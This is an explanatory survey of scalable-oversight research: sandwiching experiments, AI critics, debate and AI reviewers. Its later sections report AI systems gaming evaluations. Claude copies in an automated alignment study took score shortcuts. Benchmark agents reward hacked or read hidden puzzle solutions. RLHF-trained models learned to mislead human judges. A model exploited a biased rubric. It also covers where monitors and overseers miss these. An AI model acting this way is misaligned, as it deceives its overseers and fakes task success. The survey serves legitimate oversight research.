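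Whether a trial catches a shortcut depends on what the model is allowed to change. The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia would pass a prospective study in which the model only made predictions and doctors carried on as usual, because asthmatic patients would still go to intensive care and the predictions would still be right. Only a trial that let the model decide who was admitted could reveal the danger, and the organisers would need to watch closely enough to stop the trial in time.

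Even a randomised trial can fail to reveal a shortcut that harms a minority of patients. Suppose doctors miss a disease in 20% of patients who have it, and each arm of a trial includes 900 such patients from a large group and 100 from a small one. Without the model, doctors miss 200 cases. With it, they miss 10% of cases in the large group and 40% in the small one, or 90 + 40 = 130. The trial is a success even though the model has made patients in the small group twice as likely to go undiagnosed. Anyone who compares the groups will see this, but the trial plan has to include the comparison. In 2021, Banerjee and colleagues complained that the public documents for AI devices cleared by the FDA did not show results for the relevant groups.

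A trial can also miss a model's mistake if researchers check its diagnoses against hospital records that contain the same mistake. If doctors at the hospital tend to overlook the disease in some patients, a model that overlooks it in the same patients will look accurate. Measuring deaths or later illness avoids this, but may take years.

Like a test at a second hospital, a trial does not reveal any shortcut that works at every trial site. If nobody knows that a model depends on a scanner's settings, nobody will think to repeat the trial when the hospital buys a new scanner.

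## Sandwiching experiments with non-expert overseers

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Someone who asks an AI model whether a court would admit a piece of evidence may have no later outcome to check the answer against, unlike researchers in a medical trial, who can see whether patients recover without knowing why a treatment works. If the model knows more law than the person asking, reading its answer carefully may not help either. Scalable oversight methods are hard to test because if a system is better than everyone at a task, nobody can tell whether the supervision worked.

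### A model between two groups of people

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) suggested practising on tasks at which a model is better than some people but worse than others. Its main example was medical advice from the language model GPT-3. GPT-3's training text contained a vast amount about illnesses and remedies, but by default the model imitated internet users instead of giving the best advice it could. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice and tell that they had succeeded.

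Cotra called the design "sandwiching" because the model falls between two groups of people in ability. For example, people who cannot program might supervise a model that writes code, and software engineers would then assess how well the supervision had worked. Cotra was less interested in games such as Go, because the final result already provides a reliable training signal, as it did for AlphaZero in chess.

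*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rules in more detail. The non-experts understand what the task is but lack some knowledge or skill it requires. They may question the model, retrain it or use any other technique they like, but they may not take any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The data science students who learned to recognise chest drains from a published guide would have broken this rule. The non-experts stop when they are convinced the model is doing the task well. The experts then examine its behaviour for the first time and compare it with that of a model trained under their own supervision.

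If the non-experts turn out to have been wrong, the researchers change the method and try again. They hope to find a method that works the first time, without grading, so that people can rely on it for tasks that have no experts. Practising this way lets the experts catch failures before they do any harm.

### Exam questions and unread stories

Bowman and colleagues then ran a simplified first experiment, in which participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. The model was an Anthropic chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, small and unreliable by current standards.

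One task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from practice exams ranging from school to professional level. The other used questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. Reading a story would take 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes, so they needed the model's help to find the relevant passages. Five people worked on each task and answered 100 questions with the model and 100 without it.

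The results below leave out one person from each task. Without any help, the person left out of the exam questions had scored 84%, while the other participants averaged 57%. The person left out of the stories had scored 89%, while the others averaged 49%. They seemed exceptionally good at trivia and speed-reading. Both did better alone than the model did, so including them would have broken the design, which needs people who do worse than the model. But Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that excluding them also made it harder to observe cases in which the model's help was useless.

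| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model at its best, and much higher than people alone. Participants said they learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each possible answer separately, clearing the conversation each time, to see whether the model would contradict itself. One liked to ask for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, because "this helped me not get primed into believing false answers".

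The participants were much better at answering questions than at knowing when their answers were right. On the exam questions, access to the model raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%, above their accuracy of 75%. When their combined vote had the highest confidence the scale allowed (99%), it was right only 81% of the time. The experiment also made the task easier than real oversight by revealing the correct answer after each question, which let participants learn which strategies worked.

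### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

The participants' accounts suggest they caught the model's mistakes by cross-examining it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, obtained the transcripts and found a less impressive explanation for at least part of the gain. On the exam questions, people who reached the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.52 messages, compared with 5.60 for those who reached the wrong one. People who never consulted the model had the highest accuracy. Those who cleared the conversation at least once, as one would to cross-examine the model, were less likely to be right.

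The same pattern appeared in unpublished data from a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, where the averages were 3.61 and 5.80 messages. It did not appear on the story questions in either experiment.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. The message counts are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. People talk longer about questions they find hard, so a long conversation may have helped someone who would otherwise have done even worse.

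Some illustrative arithmetic shows how much this strategy can achieve. Suppose that a judge knows the answers to a share k of the questions, recognises which ones they are, and copies the model's answer to all the others. Suppose also that the model is right with probability a, whether or not the judge knows the answer. Together they score

k + (1 − k)a

which is k(1 − a) more than the model scores alone. The gain consists of the questions that the model gets wrong and the judge happens to know. If the judge knows 30% of the answers, the result depends on the model as follows:

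| Model alone | Judge and model | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 82.5% | 7.5 points |
| 90% | 93.0% | 3.0 points |
| 99% | 99.3% | 0.3 points |

The judge did not evaluate anything in any of these rows. In the first row, two incomplete sets of knowledge only covered more questions together than either did alone. Someone who saw only that row might mistake this for evidence that people can supervise a model that knows more than they do.

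The gain shrinks because a better model leaves fewer mistakes to find, while the judge corrects 30% of them in each row. But that share would stay the same only if the model's remaining mistakes were spread evenly over easy and hard questions. A better model's mistakes are probably increasingly on questions that the judge cannot answer either, and if all of them were, the gain would be zero at any level of accuracy.

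The scores from 2022 can be used to test the formula. The exam questions had four options, so a person who knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest will score k + (1 − k)/4 on average. An unaided score of 57.2% implies that k is about 0.43. With the model's own score of 57.2%, the formula predicts 75.6%, almost exactly the observed 75.4%. On the story questions it predicts 72%, but people scored nearly 77%. The difference might come from real checking, because participants could ask the model for a quotation and search the story for it.

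The match on the exam questions is partly luck. Each human score is based on only 100 questions, and using the model's best score instead of its plain score changes the predictions to 80% and 77%. Still, the calculation shows that the gain on the exam questions could have arisen without anyone detecting a flaw in the model's reasoning.

### Questions that participants could not answer

To find out whether people can do more than this, Recchia and colleagues needed questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know. They chose medicine, two branches of law and Lojban, an invented language with few speakers. Each question had two possible answers.

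In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. The instructions included the questioning strategies that had seemed to work in 2022. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own, barely better than guessing, and 69% of the time after talking to the model, significantly less often than the model's 75%. A second group, which also read the model's arguments for both answers, was right 73% of the time.

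An extended version of *Confirmation bias* (2025) examines the 192 questions that the model originally answered wrong. Participants got 72 of them right. In 20 of the 72, the model gave the correct answer this time, and a few others were accidents. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from what it told them, or both. Only one person reported already knowing the answer.

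In these 40 cases, people without domain expertise noticed a wrong answer. These cases make up about a fifth of the model's mistakes, and many depended on the model being inconsistent. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

### Twenty minutes of research on each answer

Participants in the preliminary experiment spent only about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up. The main study removed both limits. Its participants were 106 freelancers in the UK who had already completed a small version of the task. Each earned at least $840 for answering 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban.

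One question was which of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. The two differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 chose *klaku*, explaining that it means "cry" and that *krixa* means "scream". Someone who knows no Lojban would find this explanation equally convincing if the meanings were swapped, but could check them in a dictionary.

For each question, participants first recorded how likely they thought each answer was. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and recorded their view again. After about 20 minutes of searching the web without AI tools, they gave a final judgement. A random half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help check its answer.

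GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, or 75%. Participants with the research questions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A participant who copied GPT-4's answers without checking them would have scored slightly above either group's average and saved about 16 hours.

Participants who corrected some of GPT-4's mistakes but scored no higher than it did must also have rejected some of its correct answers. For example, a participant who corrected three of GPT-4's 12 mistakes and finished with 35 right answers must have turned four correct answers into wrong ones.

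Participants could also search the web, which gave them more help than sandwiching normally allows. Lawyers and surgeons have written much of what is online about law and surgery, so participants had access to expert writing, but they still could not use it well enough to do better than simple deference.

The study provides little evidence on whether real expertise would have helped. Professional experience in medicine or law made no significant difference, but few participants had any. The analysis also combined all subject areas, so a nurse's answers about contracts counted as much as those about surgery.

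### Why confidence rose in wrong answers

On average, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. The research was still of some use, because confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

Participants' notes suggest how this happened. Many looked for something that specifically contradicted the model and, when they found nothing, took this as support. After researching a medical condition, one wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct," although the AI was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes.

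Some rise in confidence is reasonable when research turns up no contradiction, but average confidence in the wrong answers should still fall. Suppose that GPT-4 answers 1,000 questions and gets 750 right, and that research turns up an apparent contradiction for 75 of the right answers and 100 of the 250 wrong ones. Of the 825 answers without a contradiction, 675 are right, so a careful researcher who finds none should go from 75% to 82% confident. Of the 175 answers with one, 75 are right, so confidence should fall to 43%. Average confidence in the 250 wrong answers should then fall from 75% to about 66%, because the fall for the 100 with a contradiction is larger in total than the rise for the other 150.

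The study found a rise in the average, which means that people gave too much weight to finding nothing, or that the sources themselves were misleading. The second possibility is hard to rule out with only 12 wrong answers. Whatever misled GPT-4 about a point of law might also mislead a person who reads the same web pages.

GPT-4's suggested research questions did little to help participants avoid this. Experts who knew the right answers judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards those answers, and only 55% of the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority. In the first group of 67 participants, people with the suggestions did slightly but significantly worse than those without. The difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who had clearer instructions and earned $15 for most correct answers. Even this group became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

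Ten other people answered the questions using only web searches, without seeing GPT-4's answers. Recchia and colleagues report that this group averaged 73%, the same as everyone else, but its scores varied far more. Two people scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Perhaps seeing a plausible answer first helps people who are bad at research and hinders those who are good at it. The group was tiny and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, so this is only a possibility worth testing.

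The main study's control group used a form of open consultancy, in which the judge sees the answer the model chose and its argument for it. Many experiments instead tell the model to argue for a wrong answer half the time, which makes deferring to it a poor strategy and makes almost any other method look good by comparison. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model. They stress that they tested only simple methods, on two-option questions, so their results are weak evidence of what better methods could do.

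People who evaluate powerful models may face a similar problem even if they never ask the model for an answer. An engineer deciding whether a model is safe to release usually knows that it is highly capable and can guess what it would say about itself. If that expectation has the same effect as GPT-4's answers did, the engineer will treat an audit that finds nothing as stronger evidence of safety than it is.

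### What non-experts know better than the model

Non-experts know what they want, which is information a model lacks. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around this. When a user asks for something vague, such as a website for sharing recipes, the system breaks the request into a tree of small decisions. It asks multiple-choice questions about each decision, which the user can also answer with "don't care" or "don't know", and then writes a detailed requirements document. The score is the share of the user's hidden requirements that the document satisfies.

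With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the writer, the system scored 0.554, compared with 0.359 for an ordinary conversation, which is the 54% improvement cited in the paper's summary. But a coding tool based on the same model scored 0.464 without asking the user any questions, so the system improved on the better alternative by about 19%.

Another language model played these non-expert users, and a third did the grading. The only test of the questioning system with a human user involved one non-expert and ten cases, and the scores again rose as the user answered more questions.

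The system addresses a different difficulty from the one in the law and surgery questions. It could prevent misreadings like those that spoiled so many solutions to the Erdős problems, because the user knows what they meant. But it gives the user no new way to tell whether the finished website stores passwords safely. Zhou and colleagues say the system is not for safety-critical work, which needs expert oversight.

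### Right answers reached by a shortcut

All of these experiments grade the final output, so they measure whether people notice wrong answers. When a shortcut leads to right answers, an overseer who accepts them gets full marks even without noticing the shortcut.

A judge who accepts every answer from the invented drain detector scores 98%, the same as the detector. Another judge realises that the detector is relying on drains and so rejects all 80 of its diagnoses of a collapsed lung. All 80 patients do have a collapsed lung, so this judge scores only 90%. A test based on correct answers would therefore rank the judge who noticed the shortcut below the one who didn't.

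Replacing the experts with an answer key made shortcuts even harder to notice. In the original design, experts review the model's behavior after the non-experts have finished. A radiologist in that role might well ask why the model finds only the collapsed lungs that doctors have already treated. An answer key wouldn't reveal this pattern because it records only whether each diagnosis was correct.

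In a more recent experiment, some correct answers did not count. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways for a weak model to teach a strong one. The weak model stood in for human supervisors and the strong one for a future system that outperforms them. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the strong model achieved, from 0 if it did no better than its teacher to 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct answers to learn from. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days.

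Some of them took shortcuts. On mathematics problems, one copy noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer every time. On a task to predict whether code was correct, another ran the code against tests and read off the result. Both tricks could produce many correct answers, but neither showed how a weak supervisor can teach a strong model, which was the purpose of the experiment.

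The researchers detected and disqualified these entries. To do so, they had to know what the experiment was for and inspect the methods as well as the scores, but they did not have to be better than Claude at mathematics. Anthropic concludes that automated research of this kind will need people to inspect both methods and scores.

None of the sandwiching experiments asked non-experts to notice a model's shortcut. A suitable test might give them two models that detect collapsed lungs with equally good scores, one of which relies on the chest drains used to treat the condition, and ask which model a hospital should use. The non-experts could run tests and question an AI assistant but not consult a radiologist, and radiologists would grade both their choice and their reasons. The study by Adebayo and colleagues came close, but recognizing that its planted signals were irrelevant didn't require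 expertise.

A commenter on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* raised a similar objection to the whole approach, and thought the most likely failure was a system whose output looks good to its human supervisors but isn't. Sandwiching can reveal this failure if the experts notice what the non-experts missed, but if the same thing fools both groups, the experiment will count as a success.

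### When there are no experts above the model

The design also needs people who are better than the model, and in some subjects such people are becoming hard to find. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models on biology and chemistry questions. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48% on the chemistry set and 38% on the biology set. Models first matched these experts on open-ended questions in 2024, and AISI later found that models scored up to 60% higher. Models were also up to 90% better than experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments.

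Experts can still grade answers despite scores like these. Someone had to write the questions and decide on the right answers, and a chemist who gets a question wrong under test conditions may still recognise a good answer after a day of reading the literature. A group of specialists can also know far more than any one of them. But grading becomes slower and more expensive, and it becomes impossible when the model's work goes beyond what the specialists could establish in a reasonable amount of time.

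Researchers can preserve the sandwiching setup by weakening the other layers. The five-minute limit on the stories did this, because the "expert" was anyone with time to read to the end. Other researchers replace people with models. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses a language model as the expert whose feedback is scarce, and acknowledges that this is simpler than working with real experts' preferences. Such experiments are cheap and easy to repeat, but a smaller model may not make the same mistakes as a tired or overconfident person.

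*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) relies on experts who each know only part of the answer. A difficult medical case may cross so many specialities that no doctor can name the right diagnosis, but a cardiologist may be able to rule out a heart problem. The paper estimates a model's accuracy from such judgements, each of which rules out one option, without using any known right answers.

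As a simple example, suppose a specialist reviews 1,000 questions with four options each and rules out one of the three wrong options, chosen at random, for every question. If the model answers a question wrong, it has a one in three chance of picking the ruled-out option. If it picks a ruled-out option 50 times, it has probably made about 150 mistakes, so its accuracy is about 85%.

The estimate depends on the specialists choosing at random which wrong options to rule out. In practice, they would probably rule out the most obviously wrong ones, which a good model would also avoid. If the model's 150 mistakes were all subtle, it might pick a ruled-out option only ten times, and the same calculation would put its accuracy at 97%. The method would then overestimate the model's accuracy most on the questions where its mistakes were hardest to see.

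Where no such substitute exists, people have to rely on methods that worked when experts could still grade them. Bowman and colleagues intended sandwiching to provide this evidence, and it is hard to see where else it could come from. The exam questions show how the evidence can mislead. An overseer who answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest appears to supervise well when the model is right 57% of the time, but adds almost nothing when it is right 99% of the time. A method that has passed with increasingly capable models on increasingly difficult questions would be safer to rely on than one that has passed only once. Recchia and colleagues call for tests of this kind, each including a comparison with a judge who accepts whatever the model says.

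## AI critics, debates and reviewers as substitutes for expertise

In most of the sandwiching experiments, people questioned a model that defended its own answer, and they often missed its mistakes because they did not know what to ask. Researchers have tried three ways of using a second model to generate some of the questions.

An AI critic reads a question and an answer and lists suspected flaws, which a human judge checks before rating the answer. In a debate, two models defend different answers in front of a judge, and each can attack the other's claims. An AI reviewer decides alone whether the work is acceptable, and no human looks at the case again.

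| Arrangement | Who makes the shortcut visible | Who judges it illegitimate | Who confirms that the model depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | The critic, by pointing to a passage | The human, after reading the critic's reason | The human |
| Debate | Either debater, if it helps that side | The human, after hearing both sides | The human |
| Reviewer | The reviewer | The reviewer, using criteria that people wrote | The reviewer, if it can run tests or see new data |

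An AI critic reviewing the invented drain detector might write that the model responds to a tube, and that doctors insert such tubes after they have found a collapsed lung. An engineer who didn't already know when doctors insert these tubes could then check the claim in a medical textbook.

### Critics of summaries and code

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to criticise summaries. In one example, a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that the story takes place in a video game. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to spot. People looking for flaws found the planted one 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could read eight of the model's criticisms. People with this help did not simply accept the model's criticisms,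 and the summary's author considered 71% of the criticisms they submitted valid, compared with 73% for people without help.

The method relies on flaws being easier to check than to find. That was true here because anyone could look up the relevant passage in the text. The critic mainly saved people from reading everything carefully.

Saunders and colleagues also found that the critic could sometimes detect a poor answer without stating what was wrong with it. They saw no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models.

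Programming is a harder test, because a reader may not understand a flaw even after someone has pointed to it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. Models then criticised the edited code, and the contractors rated the criticisms, knowing which bug a good one should mention. The team trained a reward model to predict these ratings, then trained the critic to score well on it.

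In one example, a program was meant to open only files inside a folder called "safedir", so it checked whether a file's location began with that folder's name. CriticGPT flagged this check as insecure because an attacker could create another folder whose name begins the same way. Someone who has never programmed can follow this objection but would probably not have thought of it.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues gave three reasons for the contractors' weaker results, in order of importance: shorter reviews, gaps in domain knowledge (for example, of particular software libraries), and the difficulty of some bugs. The critic therefore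 supplied some missing expertise, but much of its advantage came from thoroughness.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer criticisms caught more real bugs and contained more invented ones, so the team generated 28 candidates for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

r + λn

Here r is the reward model's score, n is the number of passages criticised, and λ sets how much length counts. Suppose one candidate has three comments and a score of 1.0, and another has six comments and a score of 0.4. The shorter one wins 1.3 to 1.0 when λ is 0.1, but the longer one wins 2.2 to 1.9 when λ is 0.3. The team did not know which balance would help human raters most.

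Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments wrote reviews with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone, and their reviews were about as comprehensive. They often deleted comments and less often added them. Recognizing that a bug is invented takes some knowledge. The contractors could run the code and consult manuals, but McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that people may struggle to check a criticism that makes an obscure claim.

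The critic also appears to work outside programming. The team applied it to ChatGPT training data, mostly unrelated to code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor agreed in 24% of cases that it seriously lowered the answer's quality. Second contractors who saw no criticism rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. This comparison overstates the critic's effect on people's judgments, because the 24% comes only from answers the critic had picked out, which were probably worse to begin with.

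### Right verdicts for the wrong reason

A critic that correctly calls an answer flawed can still mislead a judge by naming the wrong flaw. The judge checks the passage the critic criticized, finds nothing wrong with it, and may then accept the answer.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, tested whether models could recognise a flawed solution and then name the error. They collected long solutions to difficult problems, with expert notes on whether each solution was correct and, in most of the collections, what was wrong with it. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as two stronger models at recognising flawed solutions, but worse at naming the errors.

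The table compares how often the best model in each test and other experts who tried the task named the error recorded in the expert notes.

| Material | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| Sentences about surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% |
| Sentences about contract and evidence law | 81.9% | 58.7% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 76.8% | 59.6% |
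| Arguments that reach the right verdict about a program for the wrong reason | 40.1% | 26.4% |

These models, from 2024 and 2025, already matched or beat the experts on most of the material. The experts' score on the medical exam questions comes from one clinician, whereas several clinicians had agreed on the notes. For surgery, the experts' score is the majority view of three clinicians, and it was slightly higher than the best model's. Another model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, which adds some uncertainty to every row.

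The arguments in the last row come closest to a shortcut. Their conclusions about whether a program works are correct, but the reasoning is faulty, much as the drain detector correctly reports a collapsed lung based on the tube. Both models and experts often missed subtle errors in these arguments. The experts also disagreed with one another, so some of the material may be ambiguous. Still, a correct conclusion seems to make faulty reasoning harder for both people and models to notice.

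### Debates about stories nobody may read

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. They reasoned that debate would reward honesty if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, as stand-ins for future AI systems. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Each could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate. For comparison, some judges heard from a single adviser, who defended a wrong answer half the time.

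Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing the single adviser. The team also scored their confidence:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer, and t is how many times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continued twice and ended at 80% would score −0.42. One who stopped at the start, with 50% on each answer, would score −1. A judge who put only 5% on the right answer would score below −4, so misplaced confidence lowers the score sharply.

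Judges of debates averaged −0.89, and judges who heard the single adviser averaged −1.24, which is worse than chance on this measure.

The errors suggest that debate helped because an opposing debater has a reason to produce evidence that a single adviser might hide. In 52% of the mistaken judgements with a single adviser, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from an adviser who was hiding it. But in 46% of the debates that were judged wrongly, the honest debater had failed to make good use of important evidence.

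When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over a single adviser. Judges were right 78% of the time after an AI debate and 80% after hearing a single AI adviser, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence than the human debaters and was bad at defending wrong answers, so judges could easily spot its dishonesty.

Better debaters restored the advantage a few months later. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of stories and had a model choose the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument.

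| Judge | No help | Single AI adviser | AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In tests with model judges, making debaters more persuasive increased the judges' accuracy, while making a single adviser more persuasive reduced it. The debate result is encouraging, since future models will presumably be more persuasive.

In both studies, however, the judges lacked only access to a text, and could immediately understand any quotation they saw from it. A judge without medical training, by contrast, might see a genuine quotation from a radiology textbook and still not know whether it settled the question. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not extend to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning ability.

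Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker models as judges. On every task, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who defended a randomly assigned answer. Debate also beat a judge answering without help when only the debaters could see the text, but results were mixed when the judge and debaters had the same information. The benefit therefore seems to depend partly on the debaters having evidence that the judge cannot see.

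People already have opinions on some of the subjects they must judge, unlike the plots of stories they haven't read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people whether claims about COVID-19 were true, in 448 sessions with a debate and 448 with a single AI adviser. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but changed little with the adviser, from 61.4% to 60.0%. People became more confident after hearing the adviser, whether or not they were right. This is useful evidence that debate can help on a factual subject where opinions are strong, although people still misjudged about 30% of the claims after a debate.

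Most of these comparisons used an AI adviser that had to argue for an assigned answer. This is a weaker baseline than open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses its answer and evaluators can do well by deferring to it.

None of the debates was about how a model reached its answer. If two debaters argue over whether a patient has a collapsed lung, and the drain detector is right, the debater defending the correct answer has no reason to mention the drain. In a debate over whether a hospital should use the detector, one side would have a strong reason to mention the drain. Whether a debate can reveal a shortcut therefore depends on the question, which a human has to choose.

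### Answers trained to win approval

Critics and debates are supposed to improve human judgement, which developers then use to train models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) shows what can happen when that judgement is weak. Wen and colleagues trained models to earn human approval on questions about stories and programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct.

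The training made the models more convincing without making them better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the story questions and 18.3 on the programs. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. Convincing the evaluators was a shortcut to approval, and they were poorly placed to notice it because it exploited what they failed to check.

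If developers also train a critic on human ratings, it could learn the same shortcut and write criticisms that are convincing rather than correct. The planted bugs in CriticGPT's training offer some protection, since raters knew of at least one real fault and could see whether the critic had found it. They offer less protection against convincing but false complaints about the rest of the code.

### Reviewers and planted shortcuts

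To measure how well a model reviews work on its own, researchers need cases in which the shortcut is known. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) created such cases by planting shortcuts in tables of artificial data. Seven AI agents wrote programs to predict a value in each table and tried to improve their score on a public test. A hidden test contained no shortcut, so an agent that had relied on one would do much worse on it.

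In one task, several rows came from the same source, such as a single device, and the value to predict was

y = βᵀx + b + noise

βᵀx is the part of y that a program can legitimately learn from the row's 50 features, and b is a fixed amount specific to the source. βᵀx accounts for about 40% of the variation in y, b for another 40% and noise for 20%, so a program that learns only from the features leaves about 60% unexplained. But each source in the public test also has four rows in the training data, so a program can predict the average of their values, which leaves only about 25% unexplained. This doesn't help on the hidden test, where all the sources are new.

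Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then reviewed 1,258 runs. On average they judged 57.1% to be reward hacking.

| Planted shortcut | Runs judged reward hacking | Reviewers agreed | Agreement beyond chance (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows from the same source | 82.5% | 96.7% | 0.89 |
| Near-copies of test rows in the training data | 72.5% | 97.6% | 0.94 |
| Labels that are pure coin flips | 16.3% | 86.4% | 0.52 |

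A third reviewer from another company, GLM-5.2, agreed with each of the others on more than 93% of all runs.

The coin-flip task was harder to judge because luck can look like cheating. The smallest version of the public test had 20 rows. A program that guesses at random will get at least 13 right about 13% of the time, and an agent that tries ten unrelated programs of this kind has about a 76% chance that at least one will score that high. The reviewers drew the line between luck and reward hacking in different places. Claude misclassified 11.7% of these runs, and GPT-5.4 misclassified 21.0%.

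The high agreement shows that once people have identified a shortcut and decided it is illegitimate, models can apply that decision consistently to more than a thousand runs, which would take people a long time. The figures do not measure how well a model notices an unknown shortcut, because the reviewers' instructions named the shortcut planted in each task and the reviewers could see the scores on the hidden test.

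The agents often had the knowledge that a reviewer would need. In 404 of the 681 runs that both reviewers called reward hacking, the agent identified the shortcut or questioned the method in its written output but still submitted the result.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary code instead of an AI reviewer to detect cheating. Agents played text-based games and were given a set of files, some of which contained a way to cheat, such as the hidden solution to a puzzle. The code recorded whenever an agent used one. Across 12 models, agents cheated at least once in an average of 17.2% of three-game sequences, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. This method is more reliable than asking a model for its opinion, but the code can detect only the kinds of cheating the designer planned for.

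### Finding an unnamed shortcut in a training log

A study of training with rubrics comes closer to testing whether a reviewer can find a shortcut that nobody has named. A rubric is a list of criteria that one model uses to grade another model's answers during training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added a bias to the grade:

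biased grade = ordinary grade + 0.5b

Here b is 1 if the answer has a certain irrelevant feature, such as praising itself, and 0 otherwise. A small model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight training runs. This could lower its performance. After training with a bonus for self-praise, the model scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after the same training without the bonus.

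The team defined the start of the hacking as the step when the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed set thresholds. AI reviewers tried to find that step from the training log, which contained the prompts, answers, rubrics and biased grades. The reviewers did not know which feature earned the bonus or what the ordinary grades were.

| Reviewer | Runs in which it noticed hacking | Average error in dating the start |
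|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent, better version | 6 of 6 | 20 steps |
| General coding agents | 6 of 6 | 33 to 70 steps |
| Fixed monitor | 3 of 6 | 72 steps, for the runs it noticed |

The fixed monitor looked at three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately, but an answer that praises itself once can look harmless. The agents could compare early answers with late ones, form a theory about what had changed and count how often the change appeared. In one run, several agents noticed that the answers used the word "empower" more and more. Also showing the fixed monitor the grades did not help, and it still missed three runs.

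So an AI reviewer that can see how behaviour changes over time can reveal a shortcut without a person naming it first. But these reviewers were already looking for reward hacking, and the specialised agent had tools for detecting common forms of it. All six runs contained reward hacking, so the results don't give a false-alarm rate.

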